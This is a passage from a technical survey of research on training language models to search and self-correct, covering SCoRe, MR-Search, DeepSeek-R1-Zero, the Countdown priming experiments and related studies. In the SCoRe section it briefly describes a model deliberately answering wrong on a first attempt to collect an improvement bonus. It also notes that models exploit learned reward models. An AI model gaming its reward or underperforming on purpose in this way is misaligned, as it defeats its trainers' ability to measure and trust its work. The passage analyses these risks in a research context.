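Here q is the question, the s terms are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. The z terms are the thoughts that came before the solution and were left out by its author. Xiang and colleagues call them the Meta-CoT, for "meta chain of thought". A model trained only on published solutions has to jump from q to s₁, and on a hard problem that jump may take more computation than the model can do before writing a token. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose training models on the z terms as well, first by imitating searches written out as text and then by reinforcement. Their plan matches the two-loop account because,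 in their view, the second stage would optimise over algorithms instead of particular outputs.

Some of their evidence comes from the length of solutions. On a benchmark of competition problems, ordinary models of 2024 wrote about as much as human solvers at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, matched human length on the easiest problems but wrote far more on the harder ones, where its lead in accuracy also tended to be larger. This fits their account, but length alone can't show that the extra text is a search. From the backtracking and repetition in o1's published working, they guess that its training included examples of search. Outcome reward alone can also produce this kind of text, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though the base model already had some of the habits.

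In their own experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences of up to seven attempts followed by a correct solution and a signal to stop. The trained model wrote more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.45 for the easiest and 5.84 for the hardest, but its accuracy rose by only 2 per cent over the starting model. They attribute the limited gain to a small training set and a mismatch between the imitation data and the reinforcement training the model had already received.

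Good data of this kind is also expensive. Building a search tree for a single mathematics problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro involved completing each partial solution 128 times to estimate how promising it was. One tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

### Why examples of correction don't teach correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied the smallest possible inner loop, which has two attempts. A model solves a problem, then receives an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error. The instruction is the same whether the solution was right or wrong, so the model has to judge for itself. In one example, the problem is to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first calculates the product, 192, and incorrectly gives the remainder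 as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder on division by 7, which is 1, before multiplying, and gets the correct answer, 3.

Most models of the time were bad at this. The table gives Kumar and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, as percentages of all problems. The last row is for their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning).

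| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Without training, the model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. Training on successful corrections made this worse, because every such example starts with a wrong answer and changes it, so the model never sees a right answer kept. Pairs in which both answers are right should teach the model to keep right answers. When Kumar and colleagues added them to the paired data, the model stopped changing right answers but also stopped correcting wrong ones.

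Kumar and colleagues trace the failure of supervised training to two causes. One is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and what the model meets in use. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but the trained model has to correct the mistakes it makes now. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because the model being trained writes both attempts. It doesn't remove the other cause, which they call behaviour collapse.

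### The collapse into unchanged answers

Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the second attempt only. Both attempts improved together, so the gap between them stayed the same, although the researchers had expected it to grow. Before long, the model seldom changed its answer on the second attempt.

Two policies can earn the same reward on the training problems. One improves a weak first answer, and the other gives its best answer immediately and then repeats it. Only the first is likely to help on new problems. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, in which a network memorises the answers to its training tasks and ignores the context it was supposed to learn from. The lever-puller whose left lever always gave the reward had the same problem. The collapse also sustains itself, because a model that rarely changes its answer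 produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

SCoRe counters the collapse in two stages. In the first stage, only a correct second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the base model. The model can't earn more by answering better at once, so it has to learn to improve on a typical first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward for being correct, and the second also receives a bonus:

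bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10. The second attempt therefore earns 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, 0 for repeating a wrong one, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

A model could exploit this bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The training rule removes most of that incentive because it credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus on the second attempt does not reinforce the first. RL² differs here, because its outer loop credits early actions with the later rewards they make possible. SCoRe teaches a model to correct its first attempt, but not to make a first attempt that will be useful to correct. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing credit back from the second attempt to the first, with a weight of 0.8 and a smaller bonus, and the model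 collapsed again.

SCoRe's main reported result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH, from losing 11.2 points of accuracy between the first and second attempts to gaining 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. As a share of wrong first attempts, however, corrections rose from about one in ten to one in seven. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a related model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4 per cent on the first attempt and 64.6 per cent on the second. SCoRe nearly doubled the share of programs corrected, from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent.

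A model that Kumar and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, on single attempts, reached 61.8 per cent on its first attempt at MATH. SCoRe's second attempt scores 2.6 points higher but requires writing two solutions. Both parts of the design contribute, since the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. But over ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off, perhaps because the model had trained on only two.

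SCoRe's bonus is based on the change in correctness from one complete answer to the next. Later work on meta reinforcement fine-tuning applied a related progress reward to segments within a single chain of thought.

### MR-Search and credit for a useful failure

MR-Search, introduced in March 2026 by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, does give early attempts credit for later success. It trains a language model to answer factual questions by querying a copy of Wikipedia. In each episode, the model reasons, sends queries, reads the passages that come back and gives an answer. A fixed prompt then asks it to reflect on that answer and give another after searching for more information. The next episode has all the earlier text in its context, including the passages and reflections.

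The objective is the expected total of the rewards over the N episodes:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_{N−1}]

Each r is 1 if that episode's answer is correct and 0 if not, and γ is normally 1, so every attempt counts equally. This is the objective of RL², except that the rewards never enter the model's context during training or use.

The model writes five series of episodes for each question. To assign credit, the algorithm takes each episode's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other four series at the same turn, then adds up these relative rewards from that episode to the end of the series. Suppose the answers in one series are wrong, right and right, while one of the other four series is right at the first turn and two are right at each later turn. The relative rewards are −0.25, +0.5 and +0.5, so the first episode gets a total of +0.75. Training makes that episode more likely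 even though its answer was wrong, because right answers followed it. With γ set to 0, it would get −0.25 and become less likely.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, MR-Search with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0 per cent. With γ at 0, the average fell to 43.8. Search-R1, a similar agent whose training rewards the final answer of a single episode, averaged 42.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, MR-Search averaged 41.4 and Search-R1 averaged 34.7.

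These figures favour MR-Search because they compare its answer after several turns with Search-R1's single answer. Xiao and colleagues also give two different averages for the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, 42.1 in these figures and 43.5 where they report the effect of γ. Against the higher average, MR-Search leads by 2.5 points, and the version without credit for later episodes is hardly better than Search-R1.

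Two further comparisons are fairer because they let Search-R1 try more than once. In sequential reflection, Search-R1 received the same reflection prompt as MR-Search after each answer. In parallel sampling, it answered several times independently, and its most frequent answer counted. MR-Search did better than both. Extra turns of reflection improved Search-R1 only marginally, while MR-Search kept improving beyond the three turns it had trained on. Since Search-R1 with sequential reflection had the same prompt and the same access to Wikipedia, the difference must come largely from MR-Search's training over successive episodes.

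Xiao and colleagues also tried the idea behind E-RL², withholding the reward from the first two episodes so that the model could use them to explore. This raised accuracy from 41.3 to 43.2 per cent on ASearcher, a harder set of questions that need longer searches, but lowered it on all seven other benchmarks. Free exploration seems to help only when a question is too hard to answer with the first few searches.

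### Learning from a textbook within one attempt

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (October 2026) also train a model to gather information as it works. They state that their method has no meta-RL objective across episodes, and that it is connected to meta-learning by its aim of learning a strategy for acquiring knowledge.

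Their model receives a proof problem and a mathematics textbook without the solutions to its exercises. While reasoning, it can look at the table of contents, search for keywords or open a section. Another model judges only the one finished proof, so no failed answer can earn credit for a better one that follows. The model adapts between one reading of the textbook and the next.

Before training, the model proved fewer theorems with the textbook (51.5 per cent) than without it (55.7 per cent). After training, it proved more with the book (79.5 per cent) than without it (71.7 per cent). Its score without the book rose by 16 points, so more than half of the 28-point gain with the book came from the model becoming better at proofs in general.

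Kong and colleagues also saw a collapse similar to SCoRe's. When they rewarded only correct proofs, accuracy rose to 74.9 per cent, but the share of runs in which the model consulted the book fell from 36.9 to 6.7 per cent. They suggest that a stronger model has less reason to look things up. As SCoRe did, they added a bonus, in this case for correct proofs that had used the book, and they reduced it as training went on. They also had a judge rate each consultation. With both, the model used the book in 58.4 per cent of runs and reached its best accuracy, so consulting the book was worth encouraging.

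### What retrieved documents add to the next attempt

In SCoRe, the model makes its second attempt using only the problem, its first attempt and what it already knows. MR-Search's questions are more like choosing between levers than like mathematics, because a model that doesn't know when a government department was founded can't work out the year, but can find it in a retrieved passage. However, a lever's payoff also shows how good the last choice was, while a passage is only evidence about the answer, so the model still has to decide whether its last answer was right.

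In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the model had to find the year a department in Victoria, Australia, was founded. It first answered 2015, from a passage about the wrong department. After the reflection prompt, it checked that department against other details in the question, searched again, found a better candidate and correctly answered 2002, though none of the passages printed in the paper contains that year. In its last round, the model also gave 2002 as the founding date of a department that the passage in front of it dates to 2013. The new documents improved the search, but the model's reasoning was still unsound.

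Retrieved documents may also help to explain why MR-Search doesn't collapse. It has no improvement bonus and no stage that holds the first attempt in place, so a model could still earn full reward by answering well at once and repeating the answer. However, each new search can bring in text that the first attempt lacked, which gives the model a reason to change its answer. The credit passed back from later episodes is another possible explanation, but it did not prevent collapse in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Testing MR-Search without its search tool would separate the two explanations, but Xiao and colleagues don't report such a test. Until someone runs one, MR-Search's gains are weak evidence that a model can learn to improve its answers from its own text alone.

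Kong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the documents. When they removed the textbook section a problem came from, along with its eight nearest neighbours, the trained model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 74.6 per cent. Removing nine sections from elsewhere in the book left accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.8 per cent.

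## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the habits its base model already had

SCoRe and MR-Search both add something to the outcome reward so that a model will revise its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without such additions, using problems with checkable answers and no examples of reasoning to imitate. The model's chains of thought grew long and came to include checks and second attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described the experiment in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Later experiments suggest that habits the base model had picked up from its pretraining text explain much of the result, which at first seemed to show that outcome reward alone can teach a model to search.

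### Rewards for a correct answer and the right layout

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens. After this pretraining, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage. Its researchers argued that solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking, a complaint Xiang and colleagues also made about textbooks, and that imitating such solutions could keep a model from finding better methods.

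DeepSeek gave the model a fixed prompt with instructions to think first, then answer, and to mark off the two parts, but no advice on how to think. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program scored accuracy by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the model's code against test cases. The format component rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Apart from the format component, R1-Zero trained on a plain outcome reward.

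The training algorithm was GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies roughly 208,000 questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the DeepSeek models, describes the sources of this training data as unknown, so outsiders can't check how closely the questions resemble the test problems.

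DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on single answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the model's most frequent answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

Memorised test problems probably don't explain the gain. R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which took place after July 2024, when the pretraining data end. That year's AIME took place before the cutoff, and although DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, it concedes that paraphrases could have survived.

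The starting score of 15.6 per cent may make the gain look larger than it was, since a raw base model has not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base by conventional fine-tuning, scored 39.2 per cent on AIME. The comparison is rough because V3's training also included some reinforcement learning, but it suggests that R1-Zero's method raised the score about 40 points above what more conventional training of the same base achieves.

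### Longer answers, more reflective words and an "aha moment"

R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". However, DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 at step 8,200, and the paper attributes a jump in both length and accuracy at that step to the change.

Three experts at DeepSeek chose ten words as a measure of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the course of training. However, "but" and "however" are common in any prose, and the responses had also grown longer. Zichen Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The average length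 of correct responses rose from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. If the ten words had only kept their share of the text, their number would also have risen about eightfold. The two measurements used different questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives no sign that reflective words made up a larger share of R1-Zero's text than of the base model's.

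The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses alone can't easily explain a rise from almost nothing. DeepSeek's researchers infer that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But they also doubled the token budget in the same part of the run as the spikes, which may partly explain the timing.

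DeepSeek calls this sudden rise an "aha moment", after a passage that an intermediate version of the model wrote. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. After some lines the paper omits, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and starts squaring again.

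The equation the model had reached was correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and the first factor gives the only real solution of the original problem, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. So unless there was a mistake in the omitted lines, the model abandoned a sound derivation and then restarted it. The printed passage ends before an answer, so it clearly shows the model reconsidering its work but doesn't show whether that improved the result.

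DeepSeek measured the model's accuracy, the length of its responses and how often it used reflective words, and all three rose together. The researchers inferred that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". But all three could also have risen if the model became more accurate for other reasons and wrote more reflective text along the way. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what the model could do before training and what its reflections accomplish.

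### Reflection before any reinforcement

Reflection probably had some basis in the pretraining data, judging by DeepSeek's own account of it. The data included a lot of mathematics and code, and the company acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek didn't add these on purpose, but the base model may have picked up some of those models' knowledge from them.

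Researchers who tried to reproduce R1-Zero with smaller open models had already noticed that their base models used reflective phrases before reinforcement training. They had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Liu and colleagues ran it on the 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt and compared it with base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families.

Liu and colleagues counted reflection more strictly than DeepSeek had. They searched for 15 phrases, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", and left out "wait" and "try again" because these produced too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response contained reflection. Both methods make mistakes. The phrase search, for instance, flagged a response that was trying the values of a variable in turn, because it included the instruction to increase the variable and "check again". They therefore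 combined the two methods to filter out each one's errors.

Nearly all the base models showed self-reflection on some of the problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so without any reinforcement having taught it to. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

This rules out the claim that reinforcement created reflection in R1-Zero, but reinforcement may still have made that reflection useful. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did, so their measure doesn't distinguish a model that reflects once in eight tries from one that reflects every time. They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. A policy gradient can only strengthen what the model sometimes writes, so any search procedure this training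 produced had to start from something already present. The networks of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues started without such habits. For a language model, the outer loop may mostly select and combine habits that pretraining supplied.

**Length and the GRPO formula.** Liu and colleagues tested how much GRPO's division by response length contributes to longer answers. They removed it, along with the division by the group's standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off they kept growing only with GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The formula therefore causes some of the growth that looks like deeper thought, though some of that growth accompanies real improvement.

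It isn't clear that R1-Zero's growth has the same cause. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length, although the code may have differed, as it did in five open-source implementations of PPO where Liu and colleagues found a division by length that PPO's formula doesn't contain. Dividing by length also favours longer answers only when they are wrong, and shorter ones when they are right, yet R1-Zero's right answers lengthened as much as its wrong ones. The bias could explain the longer right answers only indirectly, for example if a model that can't tell in advance whether it will be right learned to write more in every case.

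The choice of prompt can exaggerate the gain from reinforcement. Before reinforcement, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5 per cent with Qwen's own prompt, and 0.0 per cent with the R1-Zero prompt. After reinforcement with Qwen's prompt, it averaged 51.4 per cent. That is about 25 points above its starting score with the same prompt, but only about 13 above its best score before reinforcement. In cases like this, training first has to recover an ability that an unsuitable prompt had suppressed.

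### Two small models on Countdown

If reinforcement works on habits a model already has, a model without them should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, the number game from Stream of Search. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with PPO for 250 steps under identical conditions.

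Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits, which they had GPT-4o-mini identify in the models' responses:

- Verification means checking an intermediate result, as in "Let's verify this result by...".
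- Backtracking means explicitly dropping an approach after finding an error in it.
- Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining means reasoning from the desired result to the starting numbers. To reach 75, for instance, a player might look for a number that divides it.

The untrained Qwen showed all four habits far more often than the untrained Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size, which seldom backtracked. Qwen's improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either at any point. The list of habits depends partly on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the scheme to other base models but replaced backward chaining, which was irrelevant to its problems, with enumeration, the habit of working through every case.

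Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the difference in results. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly. Before reinforcement training, they "primed" Llama by briefly training it on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had prompted to display particular habits. They also primed Llama with an empty chain of thought, with placeholder tokens of the same length as the solutions, and with solutions that showed all the habits but reached a wrong answer.

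| Llama primed with | Accuracy after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| An empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Wrong solutions showing all four habits | The same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder result shows that practice in producing long output wasn't enough. Wrong solutions were just as effective as correct ones. Since they couldn't have taught Llama the answers to any problems, it must have learned a procedure from them, which reinforcement then made effective. This is good evidence for the two-loop account because it separates learning a procedure from learning solutions.

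When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement also changed their mixture, strengthening backtracking and verification and weakening subgoal setting and backward chaining. When priming had paired backtracking with only one of the two habits that training weakened, that habit persisted. Outcome reward thus favoured the habits most useful in Countdown.

Countdown is unusually likely to produce this result. Players naturally try combinations and can check each result with one piece of arithmetic, and the priming examples came from the same game. Gandhi and colleagues addressed the last point by further pretraining Llama on mathematical web text. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of such text. From one collection, the team selected documents that showed the four habits and others that showed almost none, and had a larger Qwen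 model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama's learning curve under reinforcement matched Qwen's, while after the second set Llama improved only a little. Since the same model rewrote both sets in the same format, neither its style nor the extra mathematics can explain the difference.

The study's main claim, that a model's initial habits determine whether it can improve in this way, is therefore well supported for Countdown and for models of this size. But 250 steps is a short run compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and the experiment doesn't show whether an unprimed Llama would eventually have found the habits by chance. The study also uses the PPO implementation from the verl library, in which Liu and colleagues found the division by length. That could have inflated the reported lengths,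 though it wouldn't by itself explain a doubling of accuracy.

### How pretraining sets the returns to reinforcement

Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, on mathematics problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 3.3 to 6.8 per cent. With extra pretraining on mathematical web text beforehand, the model improved from 6.0 to 14.8 per cent. A version pretrained further on questions joined with their answers rose from 0.1 to 20.7 per cent. A base model's accuracy before reinforcement can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will gain.

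All of these studies used base models whose makers had chosen the pretraining data, and for Qwen much of that data is secret. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of text. The mixtures included three sets of solved mathematics problems in recognisably different formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 had solutions written as computer programs, and OpenMathInstruct2 had solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, a model would answer in any of the three formats. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement on school arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 or 0, and watched which formats they kept.

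Within one pass through the problems, the small model switched almost entirely to one format, usually TinyGSM's, and its accuracy rose most steeply during the switch. In most cases it settled on the format that had been most accurate before reinforcement, which was not always the most common. In one run, the model switched to TinyGSM's format even though only 28 per cent of its initial answers had that style, compared with 62 per cent in the style of OpenMathInstruct1.

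However, reinforcement can also favor the less accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture, the initial shares of the formats hardly changed, and TinyGSM's answers were still more accurate. Yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format during reinforcement and ended up less accurate than in the other run. So two base models that behave alike before reinforcement can differ after it because of their pretraining data. The larger model converged on solutions in ordinary language, although a small model pretrained on the same mixture had converged on TinyGSM's format.

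Toward the end of training, the narrowing lowered the small model's pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 independent tries, even though its single answers had improved. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same accuracy on single answers.

A format for writing solutions isn't a search procedure, and the models in *Echo Chamber* didn't produce the long chains of thought that R1-Zero did. *Echo Chamber* therefore mainly offers an alternative to the two-loop account. It shows that reinforcement can quickly raise accuracy by selecting among styles the model already has, without any inner loop in which earlier attempts improve later ones. A sudden change in how a model writes, such as R1-Zero's turn to "wait", could partly be the result of such selection.

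Chess allows a more exact measurement, because a program can evaluate every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. They then taught the models to write out a search before choosing a move. To build each example, they had a pretrained model suggest several continuations from a position, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out its branches one after another, followed by the best line. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles using reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution.

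Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement, a model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining was a good predictor of its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement. Before the gains began to level off, the score followed a simple rule:

R(C) = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement, R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. B rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. More pretraining gave a model a better start and made it learn faster from reinforcement. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

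Developers still have reason to put some computation into reinforcement. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computation grew. A weak model gains little from reinforcement, but once the model is strong enough, further pretraining brings smaller returns.

The chess models also show that reinforcement can do more than select among existing habits. On easy puzzles, it mostly made the models more likely to play correct moves they already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also strengthened some wrong moves. Reinforcement raised single-answer scores, but the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries barely changed. Because Shen and colleagues had already taught the models to search by example, their experiment is closer to Stream of Search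 than to R1-Zero. It measures how well reinforcement improves an existing search, but can't show whether reinforcement would have produced one.

### Whether a reflection changes the answer

A model may reflect often, and more often after training, without becoming more accurate as a result. Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection helped R1-Zero. They took the problems on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

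This is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems. R1-Zero answers 95.9 per cent of problems correctly on a standard selection from MATH, and on a problem it almost always gets right, reflective responses can't be much more accurate than the others. The model may also reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly. Suppose such attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time without reflection and 60 per cent with it, while other attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time. Reflective responses would then be 30 points less accurate than the others, even though reflection had raised their accuracy by 20 points. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help a model explore during training even if it does little for the finished model.

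Comparing two answers from the same chain of thought avoids the problem that models may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly. *First Try Matters* (2025) does this for eight reasoning models. It finds the first complete answer in each chain of thought, treats everything after it as reflection, and compares the accuracy of the first answer with that of the final one. On this evidence, a model's accuracy depends mainly on the reasoning before its first answer.

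The same study found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On the easier MATH problems, the model reached its first candidate answer early and then went over it repeatedly. On AIME problems, it spent more of its output reaching a first candidate and produced fewer afterwards. *First Try Matters* concludes that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, since models do the extra checking on answers that need it least.

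The design tests only reflection that comes after a stated answer. If a model tries a substitution, abandons it and starts again before stating an answer, it has searched and corrected itself, but all of that counts as part of the first try. On hard problems, most of the search would take place before the first answer. Either frequent backtracking or a long, straightforward derivation would explain the late first candidates on AIME. The study is therefore evidence against the usefulness of rechecking a finished answer, but it provides much less evidence about the search that leads to one. Comparing overall accuracy also shows only the net effect, so it doesn't distinguish a model that never changes its answer from one that corrects some answers and spoils as many others. Kumar and colleagues separated these cases in their table for SCoRe.

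Like SCoRe, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) examined reflection on request, but it used a task with no single correct answer. It measured how often models met the requirements before and after reflecting, and tested whether failed second attempts failed in the same way as the first and whether reasoning models gained more than others. It reports systematic failures of reflection. Repeating the same kind of failure would be a particularly bad sign for the two-loop account, because the inner loop is supposed to use the failed attempt. However, a model that reflects on instruction after finishing its answer is doing something different from a model that interrupts itself in the middle of a calculation.

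The Countdown experiments remain the best evidence that reflective text can help a model improve. Llama improved when its output contained trying and backtracking, but not when it contained the same amount of filler. The experiments also show a weakness in any method that counts reflective phrases. Early in training, Qwen would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high", before moving on. Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it reached the target, so counting phrases would have missed that it was still searching.

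## Why reinforcement lengthens the search: the e3 experiments

In the Countdown experiments, reinforcement worked best on models that already checked their work and backtracked. But a reward for the final answer gives no credit for extra length, so it isn't obvious why training should make a model search for longer. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism with three requirements. The base model must be better at checking answers than at finding them, the algorithm must learn from failed responses as well as successful ones, and the token budget must suit the difficulty of the problems.

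The e3 experiments measure success by extrapolation, which a working search procedure should allow. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines extrapolation as a model becoming more accurate when its token budget is raised above the one it trained on. Setlur and colleagues tested ten open models on the 2025 AIME and found that accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

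Setlur and colleagues treat the verification-generation gap, the advantage in checking, as one case of an asymmetry between skills. They define a model as chaining two skills if it earns more reward on average by following one with the other, such as an attempt with a check, than by using the first alone. The definition also requires that an ideal policy could do without the check.

They explain the value of the gap with the pᵏ model, in which p is the probability that one attempt fails. The model makes up to k independent attempts, checks each one perfectly, and stops at the first right answer. It fails only if all k attempts fail, so:

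chance of a right answer = 1 − pᵏ

With p at 0.8, the chance of at least one success is 20 per cent after one attempt, 36 per cent after two, 59 per cent after four and 83 per cent after eight, even though the individual attempts are no better than before.

If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, picking one of its eight answers at random gives it a 20 per cent chance of success, the same as a single attempt. It could do better by choosing the most common answer, if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. An imperfect checker also limits the chance of success. Suppose the model recognises every right answer but also accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20 per cent chance of ending the search with a right answer and a 20 per cent chance of ending it with a wrong one, so the chance of success can never exceed 50 per cent, however many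 attempts the budget allows.

Training can therefore raise accuracy by lowering p, so that guesses are better, or by raising k, so that the model makes more attempts. Raising k is worthwhile only if the model can check its attempts.

### What a failed response teaches

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO gives the wrong ones a negative advantage. Setlur and colleagues call the resulting part of the update the negative gradient. It lowers the probability of every token in the failed response, including the token that ended it, and the lost probability goes to other tokens. Suppose that after a certain wrong answer the model stops 90 per cent of the time and writes "Wait" 6 per cent of the time. If an update cuts stopping to 80 per cent and the alternatives keep their relative shares, "Wait" rises to 12 per cent. When the model can check its work, some of these longer responses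 reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces continuing after a wrong answer.

Imitating correct answers has no such effect. Each example ends with a correct answer, so training makes the model more likely to give that answer and then stop, but it doesn't directly discourage the model from stopping after a wrong one. In the pᵏ model, imitation lowers p and leaves k unchanged.

Setlur and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small policy that chooses among 100 ordinary actions and a stop action, based only on its last action. One of the 100 actions is correct and gives a reward of 1. Stopping too early or reaching the 100-step limit gives no reward. At first the policy is quite likely to stop and very unlikely to choose the correct action. GRPO first made it stop less often, and the average run grew from 15 actions to 45. Once the policy was choosing the correct action fairly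 often, its reward rose sharply and its runs became shorter. When Setlur and colleagues masked the negative gradient, setting the updates from failed runs to zero, neither length nor reward improved.

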